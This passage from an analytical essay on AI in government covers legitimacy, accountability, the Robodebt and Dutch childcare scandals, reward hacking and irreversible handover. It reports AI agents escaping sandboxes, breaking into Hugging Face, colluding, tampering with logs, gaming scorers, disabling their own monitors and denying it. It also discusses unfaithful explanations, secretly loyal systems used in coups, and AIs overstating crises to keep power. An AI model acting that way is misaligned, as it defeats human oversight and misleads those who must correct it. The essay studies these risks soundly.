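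*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) describes more exactly what would be missing. It starts from the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected politicians with panels of about 300 randomly chosen citizens, one for each area of policy. Guerrero argues that rich interests would find it hard to buy such panels, and that their laws would be better and closer to public opinion. Slater points out that if only these qualities count, an AI might do better than the panels.

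Slater imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. It studies the whole population's wishes and drafts laws that people agree are far better than their politicians' laws. The politicians start copying its drafts. When one politician departs from its advice and things go badly, the public is outraged, and voters decide in a referendum to let Landru make every decision from then on. Slater assumes that Landru's laws are good and are what people would have chosen if fully informed.

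Slater thinks that what he calls *authorisation* is still missing. Suppose an assistant orders new furniture for the office without asking. Her employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if he would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If he had told her in advance to decide such things herself, she would have done nothing wrong, but he still wouldn't have made the decision. A person leads her own life partly by making the decisions that shape it and answering for the results. Slater believes this is also true of a political community, and that it could not regard Landru's laws as its own doing.

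On this account an AI may write laws if the public authorises them. Slater sets two conditions. First, the public must be consulted regularly. A single referendum is not enough, and he doubts that occasional votes would be. Second, people must know what they are voting for, so they need access to the reasons for a policy and against the alternatives. Not everybody has to understand the AI's explanation directly, as long as some people do and can explain it to the rest. His model is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly prepared the question on abortion and the whole electorate then voted on it.

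Authorisation fits the intuition about Landru well, but it depends on treating a country as a single agent. Slater defends this by noting that we ordinarily say Britain voted the Conservatives out in 2024. But millions of people in Britain voted to keep them in, and it isn't obvious in what sense they authorised the change. A defender of self-rule can fairly reply that these voters took part in the decision on equal terms and can try to reverse it next time. This reply relies on equality and the chance to try again as much as on authorship.

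A law must authorise crisis decisions beforehand by setting out what the decision-maker may do. Slater allows that in some situations the public need only give a general direction. German constitutional law is more specific. According to Engel, the state may interfere with someone's freedom or property only if a statute allows it, and only through officials whose appointment goes back, step by step, to the elected parliament. A statute could authorise an AI to act, but could not easily give it that link to parliament. Engel notes, however, that Germany permits some exceptions, for instance where a private body has superior expertise.

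Even if a law carefully set out the principles an AI should follow, the AI might not follow them. In the experiment with the trolley dilemmas, the researchers also told the models which moral theory to follow. Gemini's answers changed a good deal, Mistral's changed somewhat and Llama's hardly at all, while Claude resisted instructions to reason as a utilitarian, which here meant saving the larger number. These models will soon be out of date, if they aren't already, and their successors may follow such instructions better. But a parliament that voted for a set of principles would still need to test whether the AI used them before claiming that the public had authorised the results.

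### When the ruler is far more capable

All of these theories were written for human rulers. Rost argues that they share an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways, so the ruled can follow a justification, notice an abuse and judge whether the government has done well. He calls this *cognitive comparability*. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution and gives it every safeguard he can. It has a limited mandate, humans can suspend or replace it, its powers expire unless renewed, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

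Rost separates two reasons why people might not understand such an AI. It may be opaque because they lack the tools to see how it reasons, and better engineering could solve that. Or its reasoning may be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with every step laid out. He illustrates opacity with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime. Its maker kept the method secret, although it was a fairly simple statistical model. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult it when passing sentence, provided that they received warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. (Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each case.)

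It would be a deeper problem if people couldn't understand the AI's reasoning. John Rawls held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, and people can't accept or reject a reason they can't follow. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz sets a test that is easier to meet. He considers an authority legitimate if obeying it helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. A sailor can trust a tide table without knowing how it was calculated, because she can see that it has been right before.

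Rost considers Raz's test the most promising for an AI, but doubts that a very powerful AI could pass it. The AI's decisions would change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures by which people judged it. He concludes that no improvement in institutions would make such an AI legitimate or stop it from dominating people, and that philosophers would need new theories of legitimacy and freedom.

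Rost's test could seem rigged, because an AI that is by definition beyond human understanding cannot meet a standard of legitimacy that requires people to understand their rulers. Rost answers that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely satisfy his standard of accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the framework can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any AI of the kind he describes could have passed. The objection does not undermine his more modest claim that existing theories depend on an assumption nobody had needed to state.

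Rost also assumes that the AI would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways humans can follow. That is only partly true, because many answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an AI discovered that a bank had counted the same loan twice, it could point to the two entries, and an ordinary accountant could confirm the mistake in a minute. But a prediction that the bank's failure would cause five others depends on how thousands of people will behave next week, and the AI may have no similar evidence to show. His worry therefore applies to some government decisions, and probably to a larger share of them in a crisis than in a normal year.

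### What people say they would accept

Surveys seem to show that many people would welcome AI in government. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons.

The survey question was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to the American broadcaster CNBC, researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Such an AI would vote alongside human members, who could presumably outvote it, so people who said yes were not endorsing rule by an AI. If the sample was split about evenly, each country had about 250 respondents, and chance could move a country's figure by six percentage points either way. The survey also predates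 ChatGPT, so most respondents can have had little idea what such an AI would be like. Some may simply have wanted fewer politicians.

Experiments about specific decisions give a more cautious picture. In 2023 Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach asked people to judge the fairness of decisions about policing, school places and the relocation of refugees. People rated decisions made by a machine alone as the least fair, below those made by humans alone, and gave the highest ratings when a machine made a prediction and a human remained heavily involved. Engel interprets the wider research as showing that people no longer appear to dislike algorithms in general, and that their attitudes depend on the setting and on how officials use the system. He cites a 2026 study by Arian Henning and Langenbach, which found that people consider public decisions fairer when they come with reasons.

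These results bear on whether people would obey an AI, which matters because a government that people trust needs less force. Engel notes that the best predictor of whether people follow a rule is how they feel officials or courts have treated them or someone close to them. Depositors who thought the AI had treated them fairly in the last crisis might leave their money in the bank during the next one.

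But acceptance doesn't create a right to rule. One reason is that people often can't see how well they are governed, so they may approve of a bad government or resent a good one. John Locke and others have held that rulers get their authority from the consent of the ruled, but answering a hypothetical survey question is hardly consent. The answer has no practical effect, and the respondent can change her mind the same day. Landru's citizens did consent, in a binding referendum, but Slater still thinks they needed to go on authorising its decisions.

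Approval would be even weaker evidence once the AI was in power. Governments have always tried to influence what the public thinks of them, and Engel expects AI to help them by tailoring the message to each person. A governing AI could explain every tax rise to each taxpayer in the terms she was most likely to accept. Its approval rating might then reach 90% whether or not it governed well.

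## The objection from accountability

If citizens can't tell from approval ratings whether an AI governs well, they need someone who can question its decisions and act on the bad ones. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens divided accountability into three parts: having to explain a decision, being judged on it by a body such as a parliament or court, and possibly being sanctioned. A minister who closes a sound bank can face all three.

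An AI can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may be false. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models a series of examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models began to favour the first option, but almost never mentioned this when they explained their answers. An inquiry would have to rely on records and tests instead, and it could reach a judgement wherever humans could check the AI's work.

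With an AI ruler, the part of accountability that fails is the sanction. People could switch off or retrain a bad system if they had kept the power to do so, and this would serve the same purpose as dismissing a minister or voting her out. But an AI has no career or liberty to lose, and no savings from which to compensate the depositors. The threat of removal would deter it only if it had some aim that removal would frustrate, and then it would also have a reason to hide its mistakes. In IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, the political scientist Eva Erman concludes that the chain must include a human whom others can hold accountable.

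### The responsibility gap

It may be hard to say which human that should be. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is to blame. We normally blame people for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have known what would happen. When a lift falls, we blame its maker if the cable was too weak, or its operator if they overloaded it. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour. Suppose a state's AI closes a sound bank because of a pattern it found in last month's payments. Its maker could not have foreseen the closure, the minister who used the AI did not choose it, and the AI itself cannot deserve blame.

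One reply is that people can still answer for appointing the system, configuring it or keeping it in use. The minister could not predict this particular error, but she knew the AI would make some errors and gave it power over banks anyway. Similarly, the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for a bite even if she could not predict when it would happen. The minister's responsibility also grows with time, because if she leaves the AI running unchanged after it has wrongly closed one bank, she can no longer say that she had no warning.

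These people risk becoming scapegoats for decisions they did not make. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a crash as the front of a car absorbs the impact. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but other people had designed the car to rely on a single driver for emergency braking, in a job where it was easy to get bored.

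A fairer arrangement would separate compensation from blame. The state could repay the depositors whether or not anyone was at fault, just as employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes. Blame could then depend on the choices people made, such as skipping a test or ignoring a warning. Nobody would deserve blame for some errors, but that is also true of human government, where a bad decision may pass through many officials who each acted reasonably.

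### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Benefits there depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. According to the official findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, software compared these totals with what people had told the welfare department and prompted them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

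A woman might have earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job and then received benefits until June, correctly reporting no income. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the software spread her pay over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She then seemed to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was on benefits. The department demanded money back because of this averaging, although all the original figures were right.

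Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files from each year, contacting people and, where necessary, their employers. The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to find evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier, or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. The department could take the money from their benefits or tax refunds. SBS reports that the scheme raised A$1.76 billion through about 794,000 debts against some 526,000 people. Several people who received these demands died by suicide.

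iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the official inquiry described the Robodebt software as a rigid set of rules that could not depart from defined actions. A lawyer in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the software was not technically AI.

People made the worst decisions. In November 2014, according to LSJ, lawyers advised the social services department that averaging was not lawful. The following January, a brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, mentioned that new legislation might be needed. But the proposal sent to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". A pilot then suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would produce probably inaccurate debts. Managers went ahead and measured success by the number of reviews and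 the money saved. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, both departments concealed information from him.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. It later conceded in court that it had no proper legal basis for these debts, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* records. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A later settlement brought the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World.

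A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, began investigating the Robodebt scheme in August 2022. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay at "dishonesty and collusion" and at four oversight bodies' failure to hinder the scheme. The inquiry heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, so the public eventually got a detailed explanation and a severe judgement.

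Sanctions were much harder to obtain. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose a sanction itself (IDM, *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). In March 2026, after investigating, the NACC (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department during the preparation of the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because, as AAP reports, there was too little admissible evidence and criminal courts could not use key admissions made to the NACC.

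According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, five of the six were bureaucrats. The sixth was Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The NACC found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said the NACC's findings also cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled the cabinet. Taxpayers paid the compensation.

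### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The software in the Dutch case was more sophisticated, but it contributed less to the harm. Working parents in the Netherlands can receive an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax office pays it in advance and checks later. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials received no explanation of why a particular family had scored high.

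The model selected parents for checks, but people decided what happened next. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the tax office often reclaimed the entire allowance. For example, a mother with costs of €10,000 and an allowance of €8,000 could owe the full €8,000 if she had receipts for only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. The tax office based this on a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped payments to whole groups of parents. They also refused payment plans to many parents whom they accused of deliberate or serious wrongdoing.

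*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the office €2.75 million in 2021. *Blind to People and the Law*, the 2024 report of a second parliamentary inquiry, again found failures in all three branches of the state.

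As in Australia, people inside the government had seen the problem. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in 2017 that the office had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats, and he remained in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax office, partly because the Dutch state has immunity.

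### Would a better system have helped?

Neither scandal is an example of Matthias's gap. Officials chose the rules that caused most of the harm and had warnings that the rules were wrong, so they did not need to foresee how a learning machine would behave. People were also responsible for the secrecy, since anyone could understand Robodebt's formula in a minute.

A capable AI might have avoided these mistakes. It could have read the social security law and objected to averaging, or noticed that a missing €100 did not justify a bill for €8,000. But human lawyers had already objected. A better adviser would have helped only if ministers had been more willing to listen, or the public had been able to read its advice. An AI with the power to refuse an unlawful instruction could have done more, if it had not been configured by the managers who wanted the savings.

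The cases do show how far one mistake can spread when software applies it faster than courts and ombudsmen can respond, and greater intelligence would not remove that danger. A capable AI could be worse in one respect, because if it weighed each case differently, its mistakes might have no visible pattern, whereas lawyers for Robodebt's victims could point to the same error in hundreds of thousands of debts. The AI might also make fewer mistakes, though we can't estimate how many fewer from these scandals. The scandals also concern routine administration, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions in an economic crisis.

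Australia has been slow to change its rules. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* notes that reforms to budget proposals and to departments' dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. But Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that an independent research body warned in November 2026 about another government tool, which decides how much home care old people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the human assessors are not allowed to correct its results. A bill on automated decisions was still before parliament.

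### Explaining a decision and justifying a system

Much law and research on opaque algorithms aims to give each person an explanation of her own case. A *counterfactual explanation* tells her what would have changed her result. The woman with the Robodebt demand might have learned that she would owe nothing if she uploaded her payslips. This would have been true and useful, but it would have treated the debt as her problem and left averaging in place for everyone else.

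Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that public accountability requires officials to justify the whole system. They should say why they set it up and what they told it to aim for, show how well it works, and defend how it distributes benefits and burdens. The public should judge their answers by political standards, such as its ideas of fairness, and be able to demand changes or resignations. Showing people a model's inner workings is not enough, because most people would depend on experts to interpret them, and those experts often come from the companies that built the model.

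Pamuk's best example is the British algorithm that replaced school-leaving exams during the pandemic in 2020. It combined each school's past results with the school's ranking of its students, and almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools were hurt most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to past averages, which let people see whose grades had suffered for that aim. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. The education secretary, whose instructions the regulator had followed, kept his post for another year.

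Openness achieved less in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores the risk that a child will suffer abuse or neglect. The county published a great deal about the tool and invited outside reviews. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, but other researchers found that it would have produced larger racial disparities if staff had trusted its scores. The experts never settled this disagreement, and Pamuk complains that officials did not publicly defend the trade-offs they had made.

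Justifying the whole system won't cancel a particular woman's false debt, so she still needs a right of appeal. Political standards can also fail an unpopular minority. Australian ministers presented Robodebt as a success, and voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while the scheme was still running. It ended only after its victims challenged the legality of the debts in court. The opposite happened with the exam algorithm, which the public rejected as unfair although Pamuk thinks it broke no law. Pamuk accepts that political accountability should supplement legal challenges, and these two cases suggest that a country needs both.

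It might be easier to justify an AI that handles bank failures by its overall record than to explain its reasoning. Officials could run it on thousands of simulated crises and publish how often it rescued banks and who bore the losses. People could debate those results without understanding any single calculation. The simulations may leave out whatever makes the next real crisis different, but nobody can test a finance minister on thousands of crises.

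### When leaders have already left

Human leaders set a low standard of accountability for an AI to match when the effects of their decisions appear late. Alan Greenspan chaired the US Federal Reserve until January 2006 and had opposed tighter regulation of some of the financial products that later spread losses through the banking system. In October 2008 he told a committee of Congress that he had found "a flaw" in his view of how markets work. The committee could question and criticise him, but he had already left office and so could not be removed.

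Voters may punish a leader's party after the leader has left office. Bertie Ahern led Ireland through its property boom and resigned in May 2008, four months before the government guaranteed the banks' debts. In the 2011 election his party lost nearly three-quarters of its seats. The risk of such losses gives parties some reason to care about what happens after a leader leaves, though voters' short memories weaken this incentive. Iceland went further and put its former prime minister, Geir Haarde, on trial. In 2012 a special court convicted him of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the danger to the banks, acquitted him of the other charges and imposed no punishment.

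Senior officials can escape accountability in the same way. Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department behind Robodebt, had already resigned when an official investigation found in 2024 that she had breached the public service's code of conduct twelve times. The royal commission had recommended a power to make disciplinary declarations against former agency heads, which would at least put a formal finding on their record.

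An AI could still be in service when its decisions turned out badly twenty years later. If its operators had kept the version that made them, investigators could rerun it on the same data and test whether different information would have changed its choice, whereas a retired chairman can only tell them what he remembers. The system could then be corrected or replaced. But the ministers who set its goals and decided its powers would probably be long out of office too.

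## The risks of giving an AI power that cannot be taken back

A country that permanently hands power to an AI can no longer correct or replace it if it turns out to be faulty. The AI might pursue a goal that nobody intended, or the people who control it might use it to rule everyone else. It might also make mistakes, as all governments do, and voters could not remove it.

### A score that rewards the wrong thing

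Suppose a parliament puts an AI in charge of economic policy and trains it by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical score. Parliament wants more people to have decent jobs, but that is hard to measure, so it uses the official unemployment rate as the score.

Statisticians in most countries count a person as employed if she did at least one hour of paid work in the past week. They count her as unemployed only if she had no work, was available for it and had recently looked for some. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the employed and unemployed together. Imagine a country with 9 million people in work and 1 million unemployed:

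| Policy | Employed | Unemployed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 million | 1 million | 10% |
| Create 200,000 jobs | 9.2 million | 0.8 million | 8% |
| Move 300,000 unemployed people onto disability benefit | 9 million | 0.7 million | 7.2% |
| Pay every unemployed person to sweep a street for one hour a week | 10 million | 0 | 0% |

At £12 an hour, the sweeping would cost £624 million a year, while 200,000 full-time jobs at £25,000 each would cost £5 billion. An AI trained on this score would choose the sweeping, which gets a perfect score for much less money but leaves a million people almost as poor as before.

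Researchers call a badly chosen score *reward misspecification* and exploiting such a score *reward hacking*. In a well-known example from about ten years ago, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race never finished the course. It kept circling to collect the same targets because they earned points.

Greater ability can make this problem worse. A less capable AI might know only the usual ways of lowering unemployment, and while it uses only those, the unemployment rate is a fair guide to how many people have jobs. A more capable AI can consider far more policies, including ones its designers never imagined, so it is more likely to find one that lowers the rate without improving anything else. If parliament changed the definition of employment to require ten hours of work, the AI could offer ten-hour contracts.

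A very capable AI would probably understand what parliament had meant, but if its training rewarded it for exploiting the definition, that understanding would not give it a reason to stop. Politicians exploit definitions too. Critics counted about thirty changes to how Britain measured unemployment between 1979 and the mid-1990s, nearly all of which lowered the total. The critics could at least spot the changes and campaign against the government that made them.

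### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well experimental AI agents could find security flaws in software. An agent is an AI program that carries out many-step tasks on its own. These agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around those limits, began to communicate with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were mainly looking for ways to pass the test.

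The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the right answers, through cheating, but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The break-in did nothing for their scores. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still needed a solution. Another paused over a similar doubt, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

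Some of the agents recognised the limits of their task and still crossed them. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run, and that the training had then reinforced it.

OpenAI also let in outside investigators acting for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board. Greenblatt adds that agents worked together for days on tricking the scorer and tried to tamper with logs. The equivalent for an AI in government would be to falsify the unemployment survey.

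Other laboratories had similar problems. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists cases in which models from Anthropic and Google each got into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a British safety evaluation also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

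In September OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model's accounts of what it had done were also less reliable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to train an agent to overcome obstacles without also exceeding its limits. A government would face the same difficulty, because it would want an AI that persisted with a hard reform but stopped when the law required it to.

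More cases came to light in October. Two agents doing ordinary programming work at OpenAI had disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them, and one later denied it. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI did not yet know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or were inclined to avoid being watched.

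None of these agents was trying to govern anything. The July test ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen in normal use. But these agents had to break into the systems they misused, whereas an AI that ran a country's tax and banking systems would have legal access to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that such losses of control "could easily occur in financial markets", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

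### Who controls the controllers

An AI that obeyed its instructions perfectly would still be dangerous if the wrong people gave the instructions. The economist Carvalho (2025) makes this point in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* with an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots*. Scientists accidentally create a superintelligent yogurt, which gives the American government a plan to clear the national debt within a year and warns that officials must follow it exactly. As the yogurt had foreseen, the officials don't follow the plan exactly, the economy collapses, and the yogurt demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue.

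Carvalho suggests that the yogurt stands for the human elite whom AI could make powerful, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself. He thinks people worry so much about whether humans can control AI that they forget to ask who will control those humans.

He describes two ways in which such an elite could escape control. In the first, a few companies own the best AI. Governments need economic growth and fear falling behind rival countries, so they exempt these companies from ordinary rules on land, energy and data, and support them with money and security. The companies buy up suppliers and customers. Once other firms have dismissed their staff and reorganised around AI, the companies can raise prices, or punish a firm or a country by withdrawing the service, which would be like a national strike. The state also loses income tax as people lose their jobs, so it has to reach a deal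 with the companies that still make money.

The other way could happen even if many companies sold equally good AI. Carvalho draws on research by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. Elites also needed healthy, educated workers. If machines could do the work and watch for dissent, the rich and powerful would have less to fear from everyone else and less reason to pay for schools and hospitals.

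Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says it could happen without anyone planning it. He acknowledges that cheaper AI would weaken the companies' hold when he discusses DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model released in January 2025 that anyone could download. His second argument also needs an explanation of why citizens would not use their votes to tax the machines while they still had them. Norway became rich from oil, which needs few workers, and stayed democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. A country that had already replaced its parliament with an AI would have no such institutions to rely on.

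A small group might also use AI to take power suddenly. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators today need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders. In August 1991, for instance, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

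Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three risk factors:

- A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Developers could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that systems which seem to serve the state actually serve somebody else.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or attack computer networks.

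They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three possible routes to power: a military coup, a private group building its own AI-controlled force, and an elected leader using AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

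Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument concerns systems more capable than top human experts at the relevant tasks. But if an AI already governed the country, the plotters would have much less to do. Instead of capturing ministries and television stations, they could change the AI's goals, and police, tax offices and payment systems would go on carrying out its decisions as before. If the AI were already secretly loyal to the plotters, they might not even have to change its goals.

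To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues want companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Spreading access fits the view in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that AI strengthens whoever uses it, including people who want to share power more widely. However, having several suppliers does not protect against a bad law that gives one system supreme authority.

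Guarding against the AI's controllers also conflicts with guarding against its errors. A few officials who can rewrite its goals can rule through it, but a mistake in those goals is permanent if nobody can change them. Requiring many independent people to agree on a change reduces both dangers, but it gives those people, rather than the AI, the final say.

### Removing a bad ruler

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people should ask how they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of asking, as Plato did, who should rule. Nobody can reliably tell in advance who will govern badly. Elections don't require that foresight, because voters only have to notice that things have gone wrong, even if they don't know why, and choose somebody else.

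A supporter of AI rule might answer that a good enough machine would never need removing. Suppose one year in ten under elected governments is disastrous, or about ten per century, and an irremovable AI has a 1% chance of being disastrous for the whole century. On average, the AI would cause one disastrous year per century, which makes it look ten times safer.

But that average combines a 99% chance of no disastrous years with a 1% chance of a hundred. A country can recover from four bad years much more easily than from a hundred, and after a hundred it still could not remove the AI. The 1% estimate would also have to be right before the handover, since nobody could act on a better one later. If the true figure were 10%, the AI would cause as many disastrous years on average as the elected governments, and the country would have no chance to recover between them.

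The risk could also grow over time. Friedman's rule for the money supply depended on an economic relationship that later stopped holding. A policy AI might likewise govern well for thirty years and then fail when the economy changed.

Elections work slowly and imperfectly. Australians re-elected their government while Robodebt was still running, but they got another chance to vote it out three years later. Voters would lose that chance under an AI that ruled without appeal.

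### How the way back can close

A legal right to switch off an AI can become useless even if nobody repeals it. Suppose an AI takes over tax collection, pensions and bank supervision. In the first year, a parliament that dislikes the results can bring back the officials who did the work before. Fifteen years later, those officials have retired, their offices have closed, and switching off the AI would stop pension payments for months. Parliament might then keep a bad system that it would have replaced in the first year, and its threat to switch the AI off would not be credible.

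People also lose skills they stop using. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths of the main type in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using AI. Other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the drop. Carvalho expects people to lose skills more widely, because young people may not train for work that AI does better, and would have fewer skilled people to learn from. A country might then have nobody who had ever handled a bank failure or could tell whether the AI was handling one well.

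Emergencies can quickly make power impossible to take back. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in a crisis, normally for six months at most, until Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life in 44 BC. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazi party was the only party allowed in parliament, which renewed the law.

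In a financial crisis, a parliament might give an AI wider powers for six months, renewable if the danger continued. The AI would probably have the best information about whether the danger had passed. If its goals gave it a reason to keep those powers, or if its controllers had one, it might overstate the danger, and parliament could hardly check. Carvalho adds that citizens might hand over power willingly because they felt overwhelmed by the speed of change.

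### Losing control gradually

A country might hand over power without ever deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any sudden breakthrough or hostile AI. These institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote, fight and pay taxes. Each time an AI replaces a person, an institution has a little less reason to respond to what people want.

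A government could give an AI power it cannot take back through a series of steps that are each sensible. A finance ministry lets an AI draft its forecasts because they are more accurate. It then stops hiring forecasters, and later lets the AI adjust spending automatically because ministers always accept its advice. A minister who refuses to go along would have worse forecasts than ministers in other countries, and her party might lose the next election. People who lose influence in one area can also find it harder to avoid losing it in another. For example, people who no longer earn wages pay less tax, so a government that depends on taxing AI companies may listen to those companies more.

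*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. It concludes that society would have to manage much of this risk after AI has spread, through how it uses AI and looks after people's needs. Testing a single model before release would reveal little, because the harm comes from many systems together.

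*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that such scenarios assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while people steadily lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, and the scenarios also need an explanation for why people who notice the change would not reverse it. Voters have often demanded protection when new technology threatened their jobs, and people without jobs can still vote. The best explanation is probably that people would notice too late, after dependence on AI had made a reversal very expensive. It is unclear how likely this is, because no country has gone far enough in this direction to provide evidence.

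### Human rulers are dangerous too

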